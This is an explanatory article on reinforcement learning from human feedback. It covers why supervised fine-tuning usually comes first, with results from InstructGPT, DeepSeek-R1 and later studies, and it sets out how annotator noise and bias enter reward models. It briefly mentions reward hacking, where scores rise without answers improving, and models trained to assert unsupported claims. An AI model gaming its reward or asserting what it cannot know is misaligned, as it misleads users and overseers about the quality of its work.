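# Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the annotator bias it passes on

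## The three stages of training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it, usually alongside other methods, to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In the standard form, the model first learns to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A second model learns from people's comparisons of responses to score them by what people tend to prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to earn high scores from the second. The people who write the examples and make the comparisons are annotators, called labelers or raters in some papers, and are mostly paid contractors. Their mistakes, disagreements and any biases they share can end up in the finished model.

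### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text, before any fine-tuning. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text produces a passage. This training does not specifically teach the model to answer questions. Questions on web pages often appear in lists, such as quizzes or exam papers, where the most likely text after a question is another question. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

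GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), behaved this way. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described a typical case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start discussing theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how such a text would continue on "a random webpage".

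The base model often has the answer anyway. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much later model from Meta, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It correctly supplies George W. Bush but then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona instead of stopping. Prompting can partly correct this, for instance by putting a few worked questions and answers before the real question, so that an answer becomes the natural continuation. Fine-tuning trains the model itself to give the answer and stop.

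### The InstructGPT pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is the classic account of training from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their three-stage pipeline was the template for several years and is still the usual way to explain the subject, though few developers now follow it exactly.

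OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them partly for how closely their rankings and flags for sensitive text matched the researchers' own. The contractors also wrote many of the early prompts, since customers seldom sent plain instructions to a base model. Most later prompts came from customers trying out an early version of InstructGPT.

| Stage | Training prompts | What annotators supply | What comes out |
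|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 (11,295 from annotators, 1,430 from customers) | Example responses | A model that imitates the examples |
| Reward modelling | 33,207 (6,623 from annotators, 26,584 from customers) | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses per prompt | A model that scores responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 (all from customers) | Nothing | The final model |

One of the annotators' prompts defines serendipity as events turning out happily by chance and asks for a sentence using the word. Base GPT-3 responded with three more definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same request, as on a worksheet, but never wrote the sentence.

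### Stage one: imitating demonstrations

A demonstration is a response that the model is meant to imitate. For example, one annotator wrote, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." People write the demonstrations in this pipeline, though in others a different model may write them. Most of the demonstrations were brief, and half of those for prompts written by annotators were 18 tokens or fewer.

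It helps here to think of the model as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the demonstrations, token by token, by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the demonstration, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Training changes the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The loss is large wherever the policy gave the annotator's next token a low probability. If the policy gives "Running" a probability of 0.05 as the first token, that token adds 3.0 to the loss, compared with 0.7 at a probability of 0.5.

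This is the same loss used in the original text-prediction training. The RLHF Book describes one common change, which is to sum over only the response, so the model is not trained to predict users' prompts. The loss does not measure the quality of the demonstration, so it trains the policy to imitate a clumsy sentence about serendipity just as it would a graceful one.

### Stage two: learning a score from comparisons

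In the second stage, the annotators rank between four and nine model-written responses to a prompt from best to worst. Each pair of responses in a ranking yields a preference label, which records the response the annotator put higher. A ranking of four therefore yields 6 labels, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Most of the responses come from models that have been through stage one, so they have already been shaped by the demonstrations.

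A reward model learns from these labels to give any response a single score. Ouyang and colleagues used a language model with 6 billion parameters and swapped its output layer for one that produces a number. To connect scores with choices they relied on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption that the log-odds of an annotator preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores:

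$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The response the annotator preferred is $y_w$, the other is $y_l$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model with its parameters $\phi$. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

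Suppose an annotator compares two responses to the serendipity prompt, a correct sentence and another definition, and prefers the sentence. If the reward model scores the sentence 1 and the definition 0, it assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the sentence's score and lowers the definition's.

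The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding five points to every response's score would not change the predictions, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero.

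### Stage three: optimising the policy against the score

Now the policy writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No annotator takes part. (The third stage used only customers' prompts, so the serendipity prompt itself dropped out here, but a customer's request for a sentence would go through the same steps.) The quantity to maximise is

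$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The first term is the score, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from stage one. The average of the penalty's logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

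Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that value, a response that is a thousand times as likely as under the reference policy loses about 0.14 points, which is small compared with a one-point gain in score. The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates what annotators like, and training without it would push the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. The best possible policy under this objective is exactly a reweighted version of the reference policy, though in practice training only approximates it.

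The algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy. For each token in a response, it estimates an advantage $A$, roughly how much better the outcome was than another network, the value function, had predicted at that point. PPO maximises $\min(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A)$, where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the response was generated, and the clip function keeps $\rho$ within the two limits. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when it was generated. If its advantage is positive, the update raises the probability, but the token stops contributing to the gradient above 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability, and the token stops contributing below 0.08. If updates for other tokens have moved the probability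 in the wrong direction, the clip does not apply and the gradient pushes it back. Lambert works through all these cases in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The clip limits change only relative to the policy that generated the current batch, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty is measured from the fixed starting point instead.

The InstructGPT run went through 256,000 responses in batches of 512, so each prompt came up about eight times. The starting policy for PPO had trained on the demonstrations for two passes, with a tenth as much ordinary text mixed in, whereas the SFT model in the comparisons below had trained for sixteen. Plain PPO made the model worse at several standard language tests, such as reading comprehension, so the final version was also trained to predict text from GPT-3's original training data during the reinforcement learning.

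On the serendipity prompt, the final 175-billion-parameter model restated the definition, then gave an example in which a woman named Lori moves to a city and happens upon a marketing job she loves. The response completes the task but is about four times as long as the annotator's sentence. A single sample isn't enough to tell which stage the extra length came from.

### What annotators preferred

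Ouyang and colleagues had annotators compare the models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Plain GPT-3 ranked lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, the SFT model, and the models trained with PPO. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt for GPT-3. Annotators preferred the final model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, and to the SFT model about 73% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

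These results are strong evidence that the pipeline produced what these annotators liked, but weaker evidence about what other people would like. Many of the judges had supplied the training data. A separate group who had not supplied any gave similar verdicts, but they came from the same two hiring platforms. The instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first when labelling for training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

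OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the three stages together used less than 2% of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training. It suggests, for that reason, that the method mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

### Where human judgement enters

People's judgements enter this pipeline through the demonstrations and the comparisons. The policy learns directly from the demonstrations, including their wording, while the comparisons affect it through the reward model, which reduces thousands of choices to one scoring rule and applies it to responses that no annotator has seen. The researchers influenced both, since they wrote the labelling instructions and answered the annotators' questions in a shared chat room.

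Stage one largely determines which responses annotators compare in stage two, and it supplies the reference policy for stage three. PPO adds no new labels, but it steadily optimizes the policy for whatever the reward model has learned from the comparisons, including mistakes.

### How pipelines of 2025 and 2026 differ

Developers have since changed both the demonstrations and the comparison data. InstructGPT used on the order of ten thousand demonstrations; Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million by Lambert's count. People could hardly write that many, and models now write a large share of them. According to the RLHF Book, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples gave the best results in open work soon after ChatGPT's release, but large model-written sets now do best on most tasks. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes how models that learn to reason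 with tools, such as a code interpreter, typically get their demonstrations from a stronger "teacher" model. A teacher that learned from annotators can pass their habits on to the model it teaches. Models also supply much of the comparison data.

The optimisation has changed too. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model was trained on, lists SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning as the usual ingredients of a modern recipe. DPO trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces each score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the reference policy. The result still depends on the preference labels and on the model from which training starts.

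For reasoning tasks, *PaperGym* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the dominant approach. A verifiable reward comes from checking the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on a program, so scoring requires neither annotators nor a reward model. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is related to PPO but has no value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct and correct answers earn 1 while the others earn 0, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Lambert notes that many reasoning pipelines also drop the KL penalty, which explicitly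 ties the model being trained to the one that imitation produced.

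## Why imitation comes before reinforcement learning

PPO needs a policy that produces responses and a reward that scores them, so it can start from a base model without SFT. Most developers still run SFT first, for reasons that involve exploration, format, the validity of the reward, and how much a single demonstration can teach. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and since 2025 several teams have skipped or shortened SFT and measured the result.

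### Exploration

Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of responses that the policy has sampled, so if the policy never samples a good answer, the algorithm has no good answer to reinforce.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a base model's responses to some kind of prompt is acceptable, and that an acceptable response earns 1 while any other earns 0. InstructGPT's PPO run used batches of 512 responses. The chance that such a batch contains at least one acceptable response is

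$$1-(1-0.0001)^{512}\approx 0.05,$$

so about 19 batches in 20 would hold only failures. Over the whole run of 256,000 responses, the policy would come across about 26 acceptable ones, unless the early successes raised the rate. If SFT first lifts the rate to 20%, an average batch contains about 102 acceptable responses, and the first update already has plenty to work with.

The same arithmetic applies to GRPO, which compares responses to a single prompt. If every response in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. With 16 responses per group, the chance of at least one success is 0.16% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher one. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) state in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that GRPO makes progress only when at least one response to the task is correct.

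*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a task where the starting rate is close to zero. Its simulated app links screens through icons with random names and positions, so nothing in a model's earlier training could help. GPT-4o reached the requested screen in 1.7% of attempts and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 0.4%. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, reached it in 14.3% after SFT on routes through the app. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only reaching the screen then raised this to 17.5%. The main comparison shows how far demonstrations raised the starting rate, but it has no run that applied reinforcement learning to the small model without SFT, so it leaves open whether the model could have learned the task without demonstrations.

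How much weight the exploration argument can bear depends on two facts about the case at hand. One is the kind of reward. A reward model gives every response a score, so even a batch of failures contains some that score higher than others, and PPO can improve the policy by small steps. An all-or-nothing check offers no such steps. The other is how often the base model succeeds already. Before any reinforcement learning, the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 American competition, the AIME, according to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. At that rate a batch of 512 would contain about 80 correct answers. (The average hides a spread, since the model solves some problems often and others never, and the ones it never solves still yield nothing.)

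### Format

A program that grades mathematics has to find the model's final answer before comparing it with the correct one. A base model may receive no reward for correct work if it continues into another exercise after solving the problem, or leaves the result in the middle of a paragraph. SFT on examples with a fixed layout teaches the model to put its answer where the program can find it.

Cheaper methods can also teach a model the layout of its responses, so this is the weakest of the four reasons. Guo and colleagues used no demonstrations for one model and put the layout in the prompt instead. Their template asked the model to enclose its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of markers. The model earned a format reward for complying, weighted equally with the reward for correctness.

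Some models can't follow such a template well enough. *R3S* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning in languages other than English. One of the models, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from a DeepSeek model, was much worse than the others at writing in the target language, so the researchers gave it two passes of SFT on a larger model's answers, keeping only those that were correct and stayed in the right language. They skipped this step for two Qwen3 models, the smaller of which had 1.7 billion parameters, so the need for SFT evidently didn't depend on size alone.

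SFT can also make a model worse at following a required format. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support agent that looks up records by issuing tool calls in a set syntax. When they fine-tuned it on only a tenth or a quarter of their demonstrations, it no longer produced valid tool calls reliably and got stuck repeating the same calls.

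### Reward validity

A reward model's scores are reliable mainly for responses like those annotators compared. For InstructGPT, those responses came mostly from SFT models, with some from earlier PPO policies. The annotators were choosing between attempts at an answer, so their choices gave little information about how to score text that doesn't attempt one, such as a worksheet with three more definitions of serendipity.

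If PPO had started from plain GPT-3, its first updates would have relied on the reward scores least supported by the comparison data. For example, a reward model might learn, roughly correctly, that longer responses tend to be better among real attempts to answer a prompt. If the base model produced lists of questions instead, the same rule might favour the longest lists, and PPO would then make such lists more common. When PPO starts from the SFT model, the first responses it samples resemble those in the comparison data.

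Taken literally, the argument is a little circular. The comparisons cover SFT outputs because the developers ran SFT first, and they could have asked annotators to rank a base model's responses instead. But that runs into the exploration problem again and wastes annotators' time. If 20% of responses are acceptable, a ranking of nine contains at least one acceptable response 87% of the time. If 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, that happens about once in 1,100 rankings, and annotators spend nearly all their time ranking unacceptable responses. The stronger version of the argument is therefore economic, since comparisons are worth paying for once the responses are good enough.

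SFT protects only the start of the run, because the policy moves away from the responses annotators compared as it trains. The KL penalty is one guard against that. Another is to train only briefly on preference-based rewards. In the last reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used these rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking, where the score rises without the answers improving. For mathematics and code, they avoided learned reward models altogether. A program that checks answers is as accurate on strange text as on ordinary text, provided it can find the answer, so this reason for SFT mostly disappears with verifiable rewards.

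### What one demonstration can teach

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to suggest other sources of help when it declines a request. An annotator can demonstrate this by writing one such refusal. For comparisons to teach the same behavior, some sampled refusals must already include a suggestion, annotators must prefer those refusals, and the reward model must learn to reward the suggestion rather than, say, the extra length. The policy must then sample suggestions often enough for PPO to reinforce them.

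By a rough count, a demonstration can carry much more information than a preference label. One label carries at most 1 bit, and a full ranking of nine responses carries at most 18.5 bits, because there are 362,880 possible orders. A demonstration specifies a token at every position. If the policy gave each token of an 18-token demonstration a probability of 0.3, the demonstration would carry about 31 bits. Many of those bits are useless, though. In the serendipity example, some of them encode the names Margaret and Tom, and the SFT loss trains the model on the names exactly as it does on the correct use of the word.

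Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) note other practical advantages of SFT in *PriFT*: it gives feedback on every token, does not require the model to generate responses during training, and works where no reliable reward model exists.

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) separates the value of having good answers from the value of copying them token by token. It used the same 100,000 prompts with reference answers in two ways. In one, a model imitated the answers through ordinary SFT. In the other, a base model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and reinforcement learning rewarded each response for being close in meaning to the reference, as measured by a small text-embedding model. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests against those of a baseline, Qwen2.5-7B reached a win rate of 21.0% with SFT, 26.3% with reinforcement learning from the base model,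 and 30.7% with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

On this benchmark, then, copying the answers was the less effective use of them on its own, but it was a good first step. Results on other tests were more mixed. With a second set of prompts, the same base model scored 25.0% on competition mathematics, compared with 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone, 20.0% after SFT alone, and 17.4% after SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On a programming test the order was nearly reversed. The base model scored 56.7%, as did the model trained with reinforcement learning alone, while the score was 65.2% after SFT alone and 66.5% after both. SFT improved this model's programming but weakened its mathematics, and the reinforcement learning that followed did not restore the loss.

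### Where the order came from

The practice is older than chatbots. AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The improved network beat the imitating one in more than 80% of games. In the complete program, however, the imitating network was better at proposing moves for the search to examine, which DeepMind attributed to people choosing from a more varied set of promising moves. A year later, AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and became stronger still. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so its reward is valid in any game the program plays.

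In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with human preferences on nine Atari games. The demonstrations gave the policy a starting point and the reward model examples of preferred play. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of the games.

In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied preference-based reinforcement learning to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In most of their runs they started from the pretrained model without SFT. This suited some of their tasks, such as continuing a passage in a cheerful style, because a base model already continues passages. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, working on summaries of Reddit posts, first fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries and then applied reward modelling and PPO. InstructGPT extended that sequence from summaries to instructions in general.

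A prompt can also supply the starting point. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic put example conversations before the user's request, which made a base model respond much like an assistant. They then trained the model to behave the same way without the conversations. Yuntao Bai and colleagues started their reinforcement learning from such a model in 2022. The training is still imitation, but the model imitates its own prompted behaviour, and the method needs only a handful of written examples instead of thousands from annotators.

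### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, left out SFT because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. One reason was that people who write out a solution usually omit the checking and second thoughts that led to it. They applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with rewards for correct answers and for the required layout. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. This made about 5.3 million responses, roughly twenty times as many as in the InstructGPT run.

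The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer from several attempts brought the score to 86.7%. Its responses grew longer during training, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives, though it had been given no demonstrations of how to do so.

This refutes the claim that reinforcement learning needs SFT to get started, at least for a strong base model and answers that a program can check. It does not show that reasoning can emerge without any imitation, because the base model had in effect already been trained on many demonstrations. Guo and colleagues point out that its training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

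The outputs had problems that the reward did not measure. They were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one line of reasoning. The base model knew both languages well, and a correct answer earned the same reward in either language or a mix of the two, so the reward did not discourage mixing. The summary after the reasoning gave only the answer, with no explanation. The model was also weak at writing and at open-ended questions, which the training had not covered.

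DeepSeek began training its released model, DeepSeek-R1, with a small SFT stage that it called a cold start. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says the company added this stage because early reinforcement learning was unstable. Guo and colleagues say the motive was mainly to make the product more appealing, since users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud.

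To make the demonstrations, Guo and colleagues sampled R1-Zero's solutions to several thousand problems and kept the correct and readable ones. Annotators rewrote some of these in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. As a result, R1 tends to reason as "I", whereas R1-Zero used "we" or no pronoun. R1-Zero had learned its reasoning without annotators, but a few thousand edited examples were enough to pass the annotators' style on to R1. The researchers warn that this more human style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

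The scores at successive stages of R1 show what the SFT bought and what it cost. All are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero (no SFT) | Base model after cold-start SFT | After reasoning-focused reinforcement learning | Final R1, after more SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
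| American competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad mathematics (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

The demonstrations account for the early improvement in following instructions, since the reinforcement learning that came next added only 0.3 points. A few thousand demonstrations also raised the base model's score on AIME, a mathematics exam, from 15.6% to 59.0%. This surprisingly large gain fits the argument that demonstrations teach quickly, but those demonstrations existed only because R1-Zero had first found the solutions through millions of attempts.

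The final R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. SFT may be partly responsible, but the two models differ in other ways. R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's own tests, and it trained on a good deal of general material.

### When a better SFT score predicts a worse result

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether picking the SFT model with the best scores is a good way to choose a starting point for reinforcement learning. Starting from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base, they trained hundreds of models with SFT on mathematical reasoning examples, followed by GRPO with verifiable rewards. They measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after the reinforcement learning, averaging over 64 attempts per problem. The study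 took more than a million GPU hours.

For the Llama model, higher accuracy after SFT tended to lead to higher accuracy after reinforcement learning, but accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variance in the final accuracy.

In one comparison, eight passes over the same examples gave a higher score than two passes at the end of SFT, but a visibly lower one after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B-base, repeating the examples raised the score after SFT well above the base model's but lowered the score after reinforcement learning. Some repetition helped, however. In most of the experiments, two passes over half the examples beat a single pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Training only on the shortest examples had a similar effect to overtraining. Scores rose fast during SFT, but the model then gained less from reinforcement learning than one trained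 on examples of varied length.

The exploration argument explains how this can happen. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem in 40% of attempts. The first model has the higher average accuracy, at 50%, but GRPO cannot improve it, because all 16 responses to a given problem earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. The second model produces a mixture of right and wrong answers to nearly every problem, so GRPO can shift probability toward the right ones.

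Readiness for reinforcement learning can therefore be measured by whether a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Kang and colleagues tested this measure with 64 attempts. Among the Llama models that differed in the number of training examples and passes, its rank correlation with the final result was 0.95, compared with 0.75 for ordinary accuracy. The loss on held-out demonstrations did about as well, at 0.94. This loss rises when a model starts to memorise its examples, and models with a high held-out loss gained less from reinforcement learning.

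Two other studies also suggest that reinforcement learning works better when SFT changes the model less. *GUI Exploration Lab* compares reinforcement learning runs that started after one to five passes of SFT. The model with one pass started with a lower reward than the others, but it learned faster and finished with the highest reward. *PriFT* gives less weight to demonstration tokens to which the original model assigned low probability, so that SFT changes the model less. After reinforcement learning, models trained this way scored up to 9.57 points higher than models trained with other SFT methods.

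InstructGPT seems to contradict this. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes. Loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass, but further passes kept improving both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

I don't think the results conflict, because they measure different things. The 16-pass result measures how much people liked the SFT model itself, not how well it would have worked as a starting point for PPO. The policy that went into PPO had seen the demonstrations only twice. Held-out loss is also a poor guide to what people like, because a model can assign low probability to an annotator's exact words and still write an answer the annotator would rate highly. The same rise in loss can therefore accompany better answers from the SFT model and less room for later improvement.

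### A customer-support agent with and without SFT

In a November 2026 study, Stoianov and colleagues compare the two starting points outside mathematics, using an agent that answers questions about a company's referral programme. The agent started as Qwen3.6-27B, an off-the-shelf model that could evidently already hold a conversation and use tools, so "without SFT" here means without further SFT for this job.

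Past replies from human operators made poor demonstrations because the operators could see customer records that the agent could not. Using only the sources available to the agent, the researchers could fully verify just 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in those replies. Imitating the rest would teach the agent to state things it could not know, even when the operator was right. A version trained on replies with the unsupported claims removed met the customer's need only 55.2% of the time. The researchers therefore took demonstrations from a stronger model, GPT-5.5, and discarded those containing unsupported statements.

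The reinforcement learning used GRPO with language models as judges. The reward favoured making claims that the agent's retrieved evidence supported and covering the verified facts in the operator's reply. The results on 500 past conversations, in percentages, were as follows.

| Training | Written answers flagged as unsupported or against the rules | Conversations given a written answer | Outcomes that met the customer's need |
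|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 72.3 | 89.0 |
| SFT | 13.6 | 60.2 | 80.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9.4 | 77.0 | 74.2 |
| GRPO without SFT | 8.6 | 88.9 | 71.5 |

The agent trained without SFT answered far more often but met the customer's need at a somewhat lower rate. The difference in flagged answers, 8.6% against 9.4%, is too small to mean much with 500 conversations.

Stoianov and colleagues suspect that SFT passed on the teacher's habits about when to answer and when to hand over, and that GRPO only partly undid them. One plausible source is the filter that discarded flawed demonstrations, because it removed written answers but kept every case in which the teacher had left the topic. Filtering unintentionally taught the SFT agent to leave the topic more often, raising the share of conversations it ended this way from 15.2% to 22.9%, compared with 11.3% for the teacher.

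In a live trial, the agent trained without SFT closed 84.4% of conversations without a human operator, and reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the conversations they read. For the agent trained with SFT alone, the figures were 82.2% and 3.1%. The trial did not include the agent trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so the only evidence for the choice of starting point is the offline comparison.

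### When SFT helps, when it is dispensable and when it harms

The studies differ in what they used as a starting model and as a reward, and this limits how far each result carries.

| Study | Starting model | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Base model | Human comparisons, through a reward model |
| Guo and colleagues, R1-Zero | Base model | Checked answers and layout |
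| Kang and colleagues | Two instruction-tuned models and one base model | Checked mathematics answers |
| *GUI Exploration Lab* | Instruction-tuned model | Rules about clicks and screens |
| *RLSR* | Base models | Similarity to reference answers |
| Stoianov and colleagues | Off-the-shelf assistant | Language-model judges |

SFT helps most when the starting model almost never succeeds and the reward gives no partial credit, as in an app whose layout the model has never seen. It also helps when developers want qualities that the reward does not measure. The clearest case is R1's cold start, in which a few thousand examples gave the model's reasoning a conversational style, though DeepSeek still added a reward to discourage it from mixing languages.

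Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can be skipped when the model already produces some correct answers, a prompt can get it to use the right format, and a program can check the result. Strong recent base models meet these conditions in mathematics and programming. An assistant that its developer has already trained may also need no further SFT before reinforcement learning on a new job, though, as with the customer-support agent, skipping it can change which mistakes the assistant makes.

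SFT does harm when it narrows the range of answers the model will try. Training for many passes over a small dataset does this, and training mostly on short, easy examples can too. SFT also does harm when the demonstrator knows things the model can't know, or when the selection of examples accidentally teaches the model a habit.

Nearly all the evidence that SFT is dispensable or harmful comes from training with verifiable rewards, and there is less evidence from training on human preferences. The main comparison by Ouyang and colleagues doesn't include a model trained with PPO directly from plain GPT-3. For learned rewards, the case for imitation first therefore rests mainly on the reward-validity argument and the price of annotators' time. Both are good arguments, and R1-Zero doesn't weaken either, because no annotator compared its answers.

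## Noise, disagreement and bias in human labels

A reward model learns from annotators' choices, but two annotators comparing the same pair of responses often choose differently, either because one made a careless mistake or because they want different things from an answer. Even when all the annotators agree, their choices may not match what the developer wanted. Collecting more labels corrects for careless mistakes, but it doesn't resolve differences of opinion, and it makes shared mistakes look more certain.

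### Definitions

Label noise is random error, such as when an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button, and would probably choose differently on another day. Disagreement is a stable difference between annotators in which responses they judge better. Label bias means that the labels differ systematically from a stated target, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove it.

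A simple model shows how the terms fit together. Suppose annotator $a$ compares two responses and picks the first whenever $d_a$ is positive, where

$$d_a = q + b + v_a + n.$$

Here $q$ is how much better the first response is by the stated target, such as truthfulness. Bias is $b$, the shift common to all the annotators. Disagreement is the spread of $v_a$, annotator $a$'s lasting difference from the rest. Noise is $n$, a momentary error that would come out differently if the same person judged the pair again. The average of $v_a$ across annotators is zero, because $b$ includes anything they share, and the average of $n$ over repeated judgements is also zero.

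Suppose a pair has $q = 0.5$, there is no shared shift and there are no personal differences, and the momentary errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. A single annotator then picks the worse response 38% of the time, but the majority of 101 annotators picks it less than 1% of the time. Adding a shared shift of −0.8 raises these rates to 57% for a single annotator and more than 90% for the majority of 101.

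Bias has to be measured against a stated standard from outside the labels, because the labels depend only on the sum $q + b$. If 43% of annotators prefer the first response, it may be slightly worse, or it may be better and the annotators may lean against it. An InstructGPT annotator who ranked a useful answer with an invented detail above a correct but thin one may have been following the training instructions, which put helpfulness first. The final evaluation put truthfulness first, so by that standard the label is wrong, and if most annotators chose that way, the training labels are biased.

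The target can also be defined as a group's preferences. In that case $b$ is zero by definition if the group is the annotators and the target is their average preference, but it can be large if the group is the users. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only the narrower target, the stated preferences of a specific group that was mostly their annotators and themselves.

The same cause can produce noise, disagreement or bias. An unclear instruction, for example, produces noise if annotators guess afresh each time, disagreement if each settles on their own reading, and bias if they all settle on the same wrong one. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, sorts causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotators, and separately distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

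### Hard cases

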